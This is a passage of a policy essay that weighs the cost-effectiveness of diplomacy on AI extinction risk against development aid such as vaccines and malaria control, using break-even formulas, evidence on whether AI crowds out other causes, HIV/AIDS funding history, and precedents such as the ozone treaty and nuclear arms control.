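|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present population, also counts | 29.5% |

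Only the last row gives any weight to people not yet born. Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of runs. In a third of runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

By Jones's rule of thumb, spending is not worthwhile if the risk is below about 0.3 per cent a decade and the other baseline values hold. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. Spread evenly, that is about 0.4 per cent a decade, just enough to justify some spending. Superforecasters put the chance at 0.38 per cent, or about 0.05 per cent a decade, which is too low to justify any.

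That threshold assumes that reducing the risk is very expensive. On the baseline values, spending $1 billion a year for the decade would remove only about 0.02 per cent of the removable risk. An inspection agreement might cost far less and achieve far more, or it might achieve nothing, and a model of spending can't show which. Jones also assumes that an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions this because such a system might have incentives to help them. Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right amount was, only that it was "way bigger" than current spending.

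### The cheapest lives to save

A project can be well worth its cost and still be a worse choice than another. The best-known list of alternatives is *The 12 best investments for the world*, from the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that compares the costs and benefits of development policies. The list includes treatment for tuberculosis, care for mothers and newborns, malaria control, childhood vaccines, better teaching and research on crops. The policies would cost an average of $41 billion a year up to 2030, of which about $35 billion is money and the rest mostly people's time. They would save 4.2 million lives a year, about one in seven of the deaths expected in the poorer half of the world, and bring $1.1 trillion a year in other benefits.

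Some items are cheaper still. An extra $1.7 billion for childhood vaccines would save half a million lives a year, or one for every $3,400, according to Exemplars in Global Health's *bjorn lomborg argues for the boring stuff*. In *12 cost-effective ways to help the world's poorest*, Lomborg, who heads a think tank, wants governments to adopt the 12 policies before anything else and estimates that they return more than $50 per dollar on average.

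That return isn't comparable with Shulman and Thornley's twentyfold one, because they value an American life at $7 million or more, while the Copenhagen economists base the value of a life on incomes in poorer countries and put it at about $150,000 for 2025. Comparing the cost per life saved avoids this problem. If Shulman and Thornley's package cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected five million lives worldwide at $80,000 each. If it cut the risk by 0.5 points, the cost would fall to $16,000 each. The Copenhagen list saves lives for about $8,300 each, even with its whole financial cost attributed to saving lives and the $1.1 trillion benefit left out.

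So on these figures, a donor who wanted to save as many living people as possible would fund the Copenhagen list first. The comparison makes development look somewhat better than it is, because Lomborg and his colleagues picked the 12 best of more than 100 policies, and the highest estimates on a long list tend to be too high. It also compares uses of money, whereas the AI diplomacy under discussion would mainly use leaders' and negotiators' time.

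### The break-even fall in risk

To compare AI diplomacy with the Copenhagen list, suppose that the list would save L lives in a year, that AI diplomacy causes a share d of those lives to be lost by drawing away attention or money, and that N people are alive. AI diplomacy loses d × L lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by an amount Δ saves Δ × N lives in expectation. The two are equal when

Δ = d × L / N

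With L = 4.2 million, N = 8.2 billion and d = 1, the break-even cut is about 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the break-even cut is ten times as large, or about 0.5 percentage points.

| Share of the development package lost (d) | Break-even cut in extinction risk | Break-even cut in the risk of losing a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|---|
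| All of it | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |
| A tenth | 0.005 points | 0.05 points |
| A hundredth | 0.0005 points | 0.005 points |

How demanding these targets are depends on the initial risk. A cut of 0.05 percentage points would remove about a sixtieth of the risk if the chance of extinction from AI is 3 per cent, but more than an eighth if it is 0.38 per cent.

In practice d is probably far below 1, because the list describes extra spending that governments have mostly not agreed to, and AI diplomacy can't take away money that governments weren't going to provide anyway. If there was only a 5 per cent chance that governments would fund the package next year, and AI diplomacy eliminated that chance, d would be 0.05.

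Accounting for other omissions would raise the threshold. L covers a single year, so if AI diplomacy displaced the whole package for five years, the threshold would be about 0.26 points. Including the $1.1 trillion in other benefits would also raise it. The formula counts every death equally, although a small child saved by a vaccine might gain 65 years of life, while extinction would cost the average living person perhaps 40. If everyone on the list were a small child, counting years instead of lives would raise the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.08 points. Giving weight to future generations would lower it, almost to zero with Bostrom's figures.

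### If diplomacy fails, backfires or helps elsewhere

The cut in risk has to be an expected value, which accounts for the chance of failure. Suppose that d is 0.1, so that AI diplomacy leads to the loss of 420,000 lives, and that a successful agreement would lower the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. The chances in this table are invented.

| What diplomacy does | Expected lives saved through AI diplomacy | Net of the 420,000 lost |
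|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of success | 4.1 million | +3.7 million |
| 1% chance of success | 410,000 | −10,000 |
| 10% chance of success, 12% chance of raising the risk by half a point | −820,000 | −1.2 million |
| 1% chance of success, plus 500,000 lives saved in other ways | 910,000 | +490,000 |

The third row matters most, because once diplomacy can do harm, a higher estimate of the stakes no longer favours it automatically. A summit could persuade generals that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and so speed up the race. A treaty that bound only careful countries could hand the lead to careless ones. People who work on the problem take this possibility seriously. A reply to the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* observes that many of those trying to reduce extinction risk from AI accuse one another of increasing it. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or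 factors of ten.)

Side benefits can justify a project that would otherwise not be worth the effort. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would also hinder terrorists who don't use AI, and a hotline for AI incidents might stop a misunderstanding from becoming a war. This is a reason to favour agreements that would be useful even if the gravest warnings about AI were wrong.

### Objections to ranking by expected lives

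Critics object that the decisive numbers are invented. Nobody has measured the effect of an AI summit on the risk of extinction, and when d is a tenth, the answer depends on whether that effect is 0.05 or 0.0005 points, a difference far too small for anyone to detect. Defenders reply that a minister who gives the hour to debt relief has also made a judgement about that effect, without stating it. The break-even method requires only a judgement about whether the effect is above or below a threshold, not a full estimate. Many people could make that judgement with some confidence if d is a hundredth and the risk is several per cent, but not if d is 1 and the risk is a tenth of a per cent.

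Another worry is that tiny chances of vast losses will outweigh everything else. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) comes close to accepting this, because it treats the ruin of humanity as an infinite harm, so that any chance of it above zero outweighs every possible gain. But this makes AI, nuclear war and engineered plagues all infinitely bad, so the rule can't rank them. It also can't help a government decide on a treaty that would lower the risk from AI but delay technology that might prevent some other ruin. Shulman and Thornley think arguments from the distant future have a similar fault in politics, because they would justify cutting pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject. Counting only people alive today keeps the stakes finite, so a tiny reduction in risk no longer outweighs everything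 else.

Some people reject the comparison on moral grounds. They think governments' duty to a child who will die of malaria this year outweighs a slight reduction in everyone's risk, whatever the calculation shows. The usual answer is that an AI catastrophe would also kill people who are alive today, including that child. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because many people believe they owe more to someone they know how to save than to an unknown person they might save. A government that shares this belief could protect its aid budget first and apply the comparison only to what remains. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* says of such disputes that "Politics do not form a subset of mathematics", but still defends calculation as a way to expose inconsistent policies.

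Leaders spend time persuading one another to pay for vaccines, and they could spend that time on AI instead. This answers the most practical objection to comparing the two, which is that an hour of a president's time can't be turned into medicine. Suppose an hour of persuasion raises $100 million for the Copenhagen list, enough to save about 12,000 lives. An hour on AI would then have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.00015 percentage points to do as much good. If the hour would otherwise go to a ceremonial dinner, almost any reduction in the risk would justify spending it on AI.

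### Spreading effort and learning early

Even people who accept the arithmetic needn't give all their effort to the top-ranked problem. Shulman and Thornley point out that measures against the same danger make one another less valuable. In their example, engineered pathogens pose a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and safer research and better monitoring would each halve it. The first measure adopted removes half a percentage point of risk, and the second only a quarter. If diplomacy works in the same way, the fifth AI meeting of the year achieves much less than the first, and a first meeting on pandemics might well achieve more than that fifth one. This favours a short list of priorities over a single one, except where an agreement needs sustained effort before it yields anything.

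Early effort can also be worthwhile because of what governments learn from it. Suppose a full AI process would lead to 420,000 deaths through neglect of other problems, with a 20 per cent chance of saving 4.1 million lives and an 80 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Starting it without knowing whether it would work saves a net 400,000 lives in expectation. A small trial that revealed this beforehand would raise the expected gain to 736,000, because governments could drop the process if it was going to fail. The information could therefore save up to 336,000 more lives, minus any lost by diverting effort to the trial. The United States and China could run one such trial by sending test alerts through their new channel for AI incidents and checking whether anyone responds.

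*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) derives a rule for this kind of choice, under which a decision-maker should wait for a follow-up study only if the study costs less than a threshold calculated from the first results. The rule suits a charity testing a health programme, which can recruit new participants and measure the same effect again. Diplomats can't repeat a summit with a new set of great powers, so a trial would teach them much less, and a channel that worked for test alerts might still fail in a crisis. Waiting also does harm if the transition is close. In the example, it would be better to start the full process at once if the delay meant losing more than 336,000 lives in expectation.

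## Whether attention to AI takes attention and money from other problems

The more other life-saving work AI diplomacy displaces, the more it must achieve to be justified, but nobody has measured what share it displaces.

People who fear that AI will crowd out other problems may mean that the public will worry less about poverty or climate change, that leaders will give those problems less time, or that donors will give them less money. Any of these can happen without the others. A voter can worry about both floods and runaway AI, but an hour that a minister spends on one problem, or a dollar that a donor gives to it, isn't available for another.

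AI crowds out another problem if that problem gets less attention or money than it would have got without the interest in AI. Nobody can observe this directly, and a fall in the problem's share of attention does not prove it. If AI goes from 1 to 5 per cent of newspaper headlines, everything else must fall from 99 to 95 per cent, even if the papers print more about climate change than before.

### Extinction headlines and AI's present harms

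Many critics of the 2023 statement on extinction said it would distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three online experiments in February, May and June 2024. All the participants were American except for half of those in the May experiment, who were British.

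Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that groups of participants would read about different subjects in the same tone. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

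The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
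| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so some effects would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the increases of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 were statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in May is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed significance. The larger June experiment found a slight rise instead, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. People still rated the immediate harms as more likely than the existential ones.

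In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That is a fair summary of the experiment, but the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. Showing people five headlines once can't support so broad a rule, because years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also give every harm a high score because they rated each one separately, whereas a parliament with limited time has to choose which to address.

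The more serious limit is that every harm in the table comes from AI, while the global agenda includes many problems that don't. Someone who reads that AI might kill everyone may well come to distrust AI in general, and so worry more about biased algorithms too. That distrust wouldn't keep up their concern about malaria. Hoes and Gilardi also asked how important people thought other societal issues were, which is much closer to the question here, but the answers aren't in the main text of their article.

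### Climate worries during the pandemic

Research on climate change comes closer to testing whether one global problem displaces another. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about the environment falls when other worries grow. Studies of the 2008 recession supported the idea, finding that as people worried about the economy, some came to doubt that climate change was real or serious.

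Covid-19 was a harder test, because it frightened almost everyone within a few weeks. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change as serious as before. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55 per cent called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33 per cent chose Covid-19.

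But people talked about climate change much less. Evensen and colleagues also collected 124 million British tweets, and the share that included the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent in the six months after it began. Tweets with the word "covid" made up only 1.5 per cent of the total in those months, so their addition to the total can explain only a tiny part of the fall.

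Sisco, Constantino and colleagues found the same split between worry and attention in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023). They gathered about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, according to their early summary, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020). When attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, both on Twitter and in the news. Worry about those two issues did not fall, and people who became more worried about the virus tended to become more worried about climate change too. In the 2020 summary they concluded that "worry begets worry", but in the published paper they concluded only that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry and that a finite pool of attention may exist.

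Attention to unemployment and the economy rose along with attention to COVID-19, presumably because lockdowns closed businesses. If attention to AI follows the same pattern, news about AI will draw attention to related subjects, such as jobs and electricity prices, and away from unrelated ones, such as tuberculosis.

Other studies have reached different conclusions. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) describes a study of Twitter from 2019 to 2021. Tweets about climate change became less fearful and less angry as Covid-19 cases and deaths rose, which the researchers took as support for Weber. This is weaker evidence than a survey that follows the same people, because those who kept tweeting about the climate during the pandemic may have been a calmer group, such as scientists and officials. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed and cites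 research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

The Covid-19 surveys ran for about a year at most, and public concern about a problem might fade slowly if the problem stayed out of the news for ten years. CU Boulder (2020) reports experiments in which people who briefly turned their attention to an environmental risk found it more frightening and more worth reducing. Leaf Van Boven, the senior researcher, added that a risk seems less dangerous when people aren't attending to it.

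Concern about climate change is probably also harder to displace than concern about many other problems. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. School strikes, Australian wildfires and a new British emissions law between their two surveys may also have offset some of the pandemic's effect. Most voters in rich countries have no comparable worry about debt relief or childhood vaccines, so the climate results are less reassuring about those issues.

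### Polls that don't make people choose

Pollsters usually ask whether AI is a priority, but not which problems it should come ahead of. A YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023 found that 70 per cent agreed with the wording of the extinction statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent agreed.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put the same statement to the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares gave the talk, which was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 93 per cent agreed before it and 96 per cent agreed after. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 per cent. These figures leave out about half the audience of 180, and people who attend such a talk are not typical of the public.

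The talk evidently made AI seem more urgent to people who had just spent an hour on it, much as we would expect from the Boulder experiments. That doesn't show that anyone became less concerned about pandemics or nuclear war, because a person can agree with the sentence about AI and with the same sentence about ten other problems.

The World Economic Forum's survey for 2026 ranks risks against one another, but a ranking has the same defect as a share. If AI moves up a place, another risk must move down, even if nobody has become less worried about it. A poll could detect crowding out by asking the same people to rate how serious hunger, war, climate change and AI are, each on its own scale, before and after a month of heavy news about AI.

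### What the UN speeches can show

The most quoted evidence about leaders' attention comes from the General Assembly's debate in September 2026. Four counts of the speeches are in circulation.

| Who counted | Speakers who raised AI | Speakers who raised climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president | 128 of 194 delegations (66%) | fewer than raised AI |
| Rahman's spokesperson, "preliminary" figures | more than 60% | nearly three quarters |
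| An unnamed analysis | 122 countries | not given |
| Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy | 135 leaders | not given |

*The Takeaway Day 6* (Global Issues, 2026) and *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕* (Shang, 2026) both report that Rahman gave these figures in a closing speech, and that more delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights. A News reports the spokesperson's figures and the unnamed analysis. Gill's number comes from *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026).

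The figures for AI range from about 63 to 70 per cent of 194 speakers, and small differences in method could explain the spread. One count might include a speech that mentions only "algorithms" or Trump's "super intelligence", and another might exclude it. Gill spoke of leaders who raised AI during the whole high-level week, so that count may include other meetings.

The figures for climate change conflict. Three quarters of 194 is about 145, well above 128, so Rahman and the spokesperson can't both be right if they counted the same thing. None of the four counts came with search terms or any other explanation of its method. One guess is that Rahman's staff searched for the phrase "climate change", while the spokesperson's figure for "climate challenges" also included droughts, floods and rising seas. Until someone publishes the method, the debate can't serve as proof that AI has overtaken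 climate change.

Either way, the counts are poor evidence that AI is crowding out climate change. On the spokesperson's figures, at least a third of speakers must have mentioned both subjects, because 60 per cent and nearly 75 per cent add up to far more than 100. Rahman compared the 128 delegations with five in 2022, and Gill compared the 135 leaders with three in 2017, but neither gave an earlier figure for climate change. Without one, the counts can't show whether speakers dropped climate change to make room for AI or mentioned AI as well.

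Adding a paragraph on AI to a speech takes very little time. The suggested limit for a speech is 15 minutes, and Reilly notes that many heads of state exceed it because nobody cuts them off. Two sentences on AI take perhaps 15 seconds, less than 2 per cent of the suggested time. A speaker who gives AI those 15 seconds is counted the same as one who gives it ten minutes.

A mention of AI also doesn't show what the speaker wants done about it. The 128 presumably include both Trump, who rejected any global scheme to control AI, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, who called it an "unforgivable historical omission" not to address the regulation of AI and big technology companies, Xinhua reports. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, promised an AI hub that would work on climate change, health and food security, so his remarks on AI also gave attention to those older problems.

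The calendar of meetings is a slightly better measure of whether AI is displacing other subjects than the speeches are, since each meeting takes up a room, staff and hours of ministers' time. The Assembly's high-level meetings around the debate were on subjects such as climate action and pandemics, and AI had only its session in the Security Council. So AI had not displaced the older subjects. But officials plan these meetings long in advance, and several marked anniversaries, so any displacement would appear in later years.

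Governments' actions are even better evidence, at least about whether concerns within AI policy compete for attention. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as extreme risks. At the Bletchley Park summit a few days later, three of the four discussions about risks dealt mainly with extreme dangers and one with threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The summit's organisers had only two days and had to choose among topics, whereas the order could be long enough to cover them all. Crowding out is therefore most likely where time is fixed, as it is at summits and in the schedules of heads of government.

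Attention to AI probably takes the most from other problems in small states. In November 2026 Barbados hosted a UN summit on AI safety with about 150 expected participants. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, is best known abroad for campaigning to get climate finance for poor countries. The officials who prepared the summit could not spend those weeks on that campaign, although Mottley may have gained contacts and goodwill that will help it.

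### How HIV/AIDS reached the top of the agenda

HIV/AIDS is the best precedent for judging whether attention to AI would take money from other problems. It rose from neglect to the top of the global agenda within a few years, and donors then spent enough on it for economists to study whether other causes lost funding.

*The history of AIDS exceptionalism* (Smith and Whiteside, 2010) describes how this happened. In 1990 and 1991 developing countries received only 6 per cent of the world's spending on HIV prevention. UN agencies formed a joint programme, UNAIDS, in 1996, and two years later it published the first comprehensive data on the epidemic's global scale. In 2000 the American vice-president, Al Gore, said that HIV threatened armies and peacekeeping as well as individuals. The Security Council then passed Resolution 1308, warning that an unchecked pandemic might endanger stability and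 security.

This was securitisation, and it worked even though there was little evidence that HIV caused insecurity, as Smith and Whiteside point out. In 2001 Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked for a "war chest" of $7 billion to $10 billion. The General Assembly held a special session, the kind of meeting Glenn's panel wants for artificial general intelligence, and 189 countries agreed that HIV/AIDS was a development issue of the highest priority. Donors set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002. The next year President George W. Bush pledged $15 billion to a new American programme, PEPFAR.

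Shiffman reports in *HIV/AIDS and the rest of the global health agenda* that yearly funding for HIV/AIDS in low- and middle-income countries had reached $8.3 billion by 2005, 28 times the 1996 level. Donors could also buy drugs that kept patients alive. These cost more than $25,000 a year per person when they first appeared, about $10,000 by 2000 and less than $100 by 2010. Donors can't buy a comparable product to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, which is one reason to doubt that a special session on AI would raise money on this scale.

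A backlash against HIV spending began around 2007. Roger England, the best-known critic, complained in the *British Medical Journal* that HIV caused 3.7 per cent of deaths but received 25 per cent of international health aid. He wanted more of the money to go to bed nets, immunisation and childhood diseases. The mismatch alone doesn't prove that the money was misallocated, since it should go where the next dollar does most good, and treating an infectious disease also protects people who don't have it. The 25 per cent figure is also uncertain. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* cites estimates of 23 and 47 per cent for HIV's share of health aid in 2007.

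HIV funding was harder to defend in some countries. In Uganda and Ethiopia, HIV money in 2003 and 2004 exceeded the government's yearly health budget, according to *‘Show me the money’*, an analysis of American health aid. Rwanda, where 3 per cent of people had HIV, received $47 million for it and $18 million for malaria, then the country's leading cause of death. In a report, the Rwandan government called this "a gross misallocation of resources" and blamed the donors. In an interview for *How countries cope with competing demands and expectations*, a donor's representative in Ghana said HIV money was "dwarfing all kinds of other things".

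### Did HIV money displace other health aid?

In a 2008 study of donors' commitments, summarised by the Center for Global Development, Jeremy Shiffman of Syracuse University found that HIV's share of health aid rose from around 5 per cent in 1992–93 to about 30 per cent in 2003–05. Over the same period total health aid grew fourfold, from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion. Aid for everything other than HIV therefore tripled, from roughly $2.6 billion to $7.8 billion, even though its share of the total fell by a quarter.

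Only aid for family planning fell in real terms. Aid for health systems and for other infectious diseases grew, though much more slowly than aid for HIV. Even that fall may have had causes other than the growth in HIV aid, since American governments have long fought over abortion and contraception abroad.

An individual donor's spending could follow a different pattern from the total. American aid for health systems "plummeted" between 1998 and 2003 as HIV aid surged, according to the Center for Global Development's *HIV/AIDS Response Crowding Out Other Health Initiatives?* (2006). *‘Show me the money’* covered 1995 to 2019 and found that American HIV money seemed to add to other health aid, because total health aid rose with it, but the shares for health systems and reproductive health fell.

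None of these comparisons shows what other diseases would have received if HIV had stayed obscure. Lordan, Tang and Carmignani, in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, tried to estimate this for 44 countries between 1991 and 2007. In simplified form, their equation is

W(j, t) = a × H(j, t) + b × H(j, t−1) + c × W(j, t−1) + other factors

W is the logarithm of the aid that country *j* received in year *t* for another health problem, such as malaria, and H is the logarithm of its HIV aid. A negative *a* means that aid for the other problem falls in the same year that HIV aid rises, and a negative *b* means that it falls a year later. The term with *c* allows for donors' habit of repeating last year's grants. The other factors include national income, HIV aid to the rest of the world, anything about a country that stays the same over time, and anything common to all countries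 in a given year.

| Other health aid | What happened when a country's HIV aid rose by 1% |
|---|---|
| Health systems | Fell by 0.09% in the same year |
| Malaria | Fell by 11% a year later |
| Tuberculosis | No clear change |
| Everything else | No clear change |

The result for health systems is believable. It implies that a country whose HIV aid doubled would lose about 6 per cent of its aid for clinics, staff and supplies. The result for malaria is not believable, because it implies that a 10 per cent rise in HIV aid would cut a country's malaria aid by nearly two thirds within a year, and HIV aid rose by far more than 10 per cent in those years. Something is probably wrong with the estimate, so it is weak evidence that HIV aid took any money from malaria programmes.

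Tuberculosis funding may have avoided these losses because HIV makes people much more likely to fall ill with tuberculosis, so donors had reason to fund the two together. None of the losses appeared in countries where at most 1 per cent of adults had HIV. Lordan and colleagues also found no sign that HIV money for one country reduced health aid to another.

HIV programmes may have helped other patients too. Smith and Whiteside cite research in which HIV funding increased access to other health services in many poorly served areas. Overall, most of the HIV money seems to have been new rather than taken from other health programmes, though health systems appear to have suffered modest losses in the countries where the epidemic was worst.

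HIV/AIDS also remained a funding priority after the emergency had passed. It consistently received the largest share of global health aid until Covid-19, according to *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning*, although the World Health Organization and donors had agreed in 2007 to give health systems more priority. Heart disease, diabetes and other non-communicable diseases still receive little aid relative to the harm they cause. A large fund for AI might likewise keep receiving money long after AI is no longer neglected.

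### A new claim on a shrinking budget

HIV became a global priority while aid was growing. Total development aid from donor countries rose from $53.6 billion in 2000 to $61.1 billion in 2003, so donors could fund HIV programmes without cutting existing ones. AI has reached the UN's agenda while aid is shrinking, so a new fund is more likely to take money from an existing one.

So far, though, governments have given other reasons for their cuts. Trump froze American foreign aid in January 2025, saying that much of it did not serve American interests, and later closed the aid agency USAID. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. Slodkowski (2026) reports in *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* that the United States has also withdrawn from several UN agencies and sharply cut its funding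 of the UN, which Trump and others call bloated and ineffective.

The reasons governments give for cutting foreign aid aren't always the real ones, but military spending and opposition to aid itself are plausible. Governments spend far more on their armies than on AI risk, and a president who dislikes foreign aid doesn't need AI as a reason to cut it. A health minister in Malawi who has lost American money for HIV clinics lost it because of American politics, not AI safety.

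The Global Fund on AI that Guterres proposed is the most likely future competitor for aid money, because it would seek up to $3 billion from the same donors. The policies on the Copenhagen list save a life for about $8,300. If donors took the full $3 billion from programmes that save lives at that cost, about 360,000 people who might have lived would die, unless the fund's own health and farming projects saved as many.

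That fund would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Measures against that danger, such as shared tests, incident reports and inspections, are much cheaper. Rich countries could pay for them from their security and technology budgets rather than the budgets that fund vaccines.

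## Whether a central place on the agenda leads to action

High-level meetings on AI take attention away from other problems, so they are worthwhile only if governments then act on the danger. Governments have jointly tried to control several earlier threats, with very different results. The closest comparisons are atomic energy, ozone depletion, climate change and autonomous weapons, because in each case the main countries had to limit something that they or their companies wanted to do.

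### Atomic energy and the ozone layer

Atomic energy was at the top of the UN's agenda in January 1946, when the General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to find ways of eliminating atomic weapons and keeping atomic energy for peaceful uses. In June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of production, from uranium mines to reactors. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto punishment for violations.

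The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and that the great powers keep their veto. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while only the Americans knew how to build a bomb, and Gromyko's would have disarmed the Americans with no reliable way to check what Soviet engineers were doing. In December the commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could go no further without Soviet consent.

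The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and international controls came only later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, dates from 1957. The partial test ban followed in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, by which time five countries had the bomb. Arms controls can also break down after countries agree to them. According to FIIA, a Finnish institute for foreign policy research, the United States left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, and Russia suspended its part in the last treaty limiting long-range weapons in 2023.

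Governments used a much lower-profile process to protect the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. The UN Environment Programme, a small agency in Nairobi, ran the talks, and most of the participants were environment officials, scientists and lawyers. In 1985 they agreed on a convention that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 the Montreal Protocol committed industrial countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Every UN member has since joined, and countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals it covers.

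The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because of its design. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out was expensive. They could tighten the limits on listed chemicals as the science improved, without ratifying a new treaty. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid their compliance costs.

The United States also had good reasons to want a deal. American officials had calculated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than the cost of replacing CFCs, and the largest producer, the American company DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. Like CFCs, frontier AI comes from a few companies. But nobody can yet sell an equally useful replacement that is certain to be safe, and the American and Chinese governments both expect their AI industries to make their countries stronger.

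### Climate change and autonomous weapons

Climate change has its own treaty and a conference that has met almost every year since 1995, often with heads of government attending. Supporters of putting AI first want the same for AI. *Q&A* (Chandrasekhar and Lempriere, 2026), a guide to the candidates for UN Secretary-General, credits then Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon with brokering the talks that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement. Ban also secured early support from the United States and China, so the agreement took effect within a year, compared with eight years for the Kyoto Protocol.

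Governments did much less than this prominence might suggest. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are about 60 per cent higher than in 1995. Rich countries met their goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance two years late. The United States never ratified Kyoto and has left the Paris Agreement twice. Emissions might well have grown faster without the conferences, and campaigners can hold each government to its national target. A standing process has kept climate change on the agenda through several changes of government in Washington, but it hasn't made countries accept costs they wanted to avoid.

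Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, had a narrow technical forum much like the one for ozone. Experts have met in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 2021 the members failed to agree even to start negotiating, with Russia, the United States and others opposed, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

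Governments met again in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, as Guterres had asked governments to do by the end of the year. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that diplomats are very slow. Activists blamed Russia above all, and said that the United States also wanted fewer restrictions.

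Supporters of a ban could leave the Geneva talks and write their own treaty, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Diplomats quoted by Anews objected that a ban signed only by countries that don't make the weapons would be of little use. The landmine treaty made the weapon disreputable well beyond the countries that joined. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left because they fear a Russian attack.

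| Problem | Prominence | Where governments negotiated | What the great powers stood to gain from a deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | As high as possible | UN commission under the Security Council | Safety, but only if the other side didn't cheat | No deal; first controls 11 to 22 years later |
| Ozone layer | Fairly low until 1985 | Technical talks under a small UN agency | For the United States, far more than it would cost | Binding limits in 1987, tightened since |
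| Climate change | High since the 1990s | Yearly conferences that decide by consensus | A lot in the long run, at a high cost now | National targets that each country sets itself; higher emissions |
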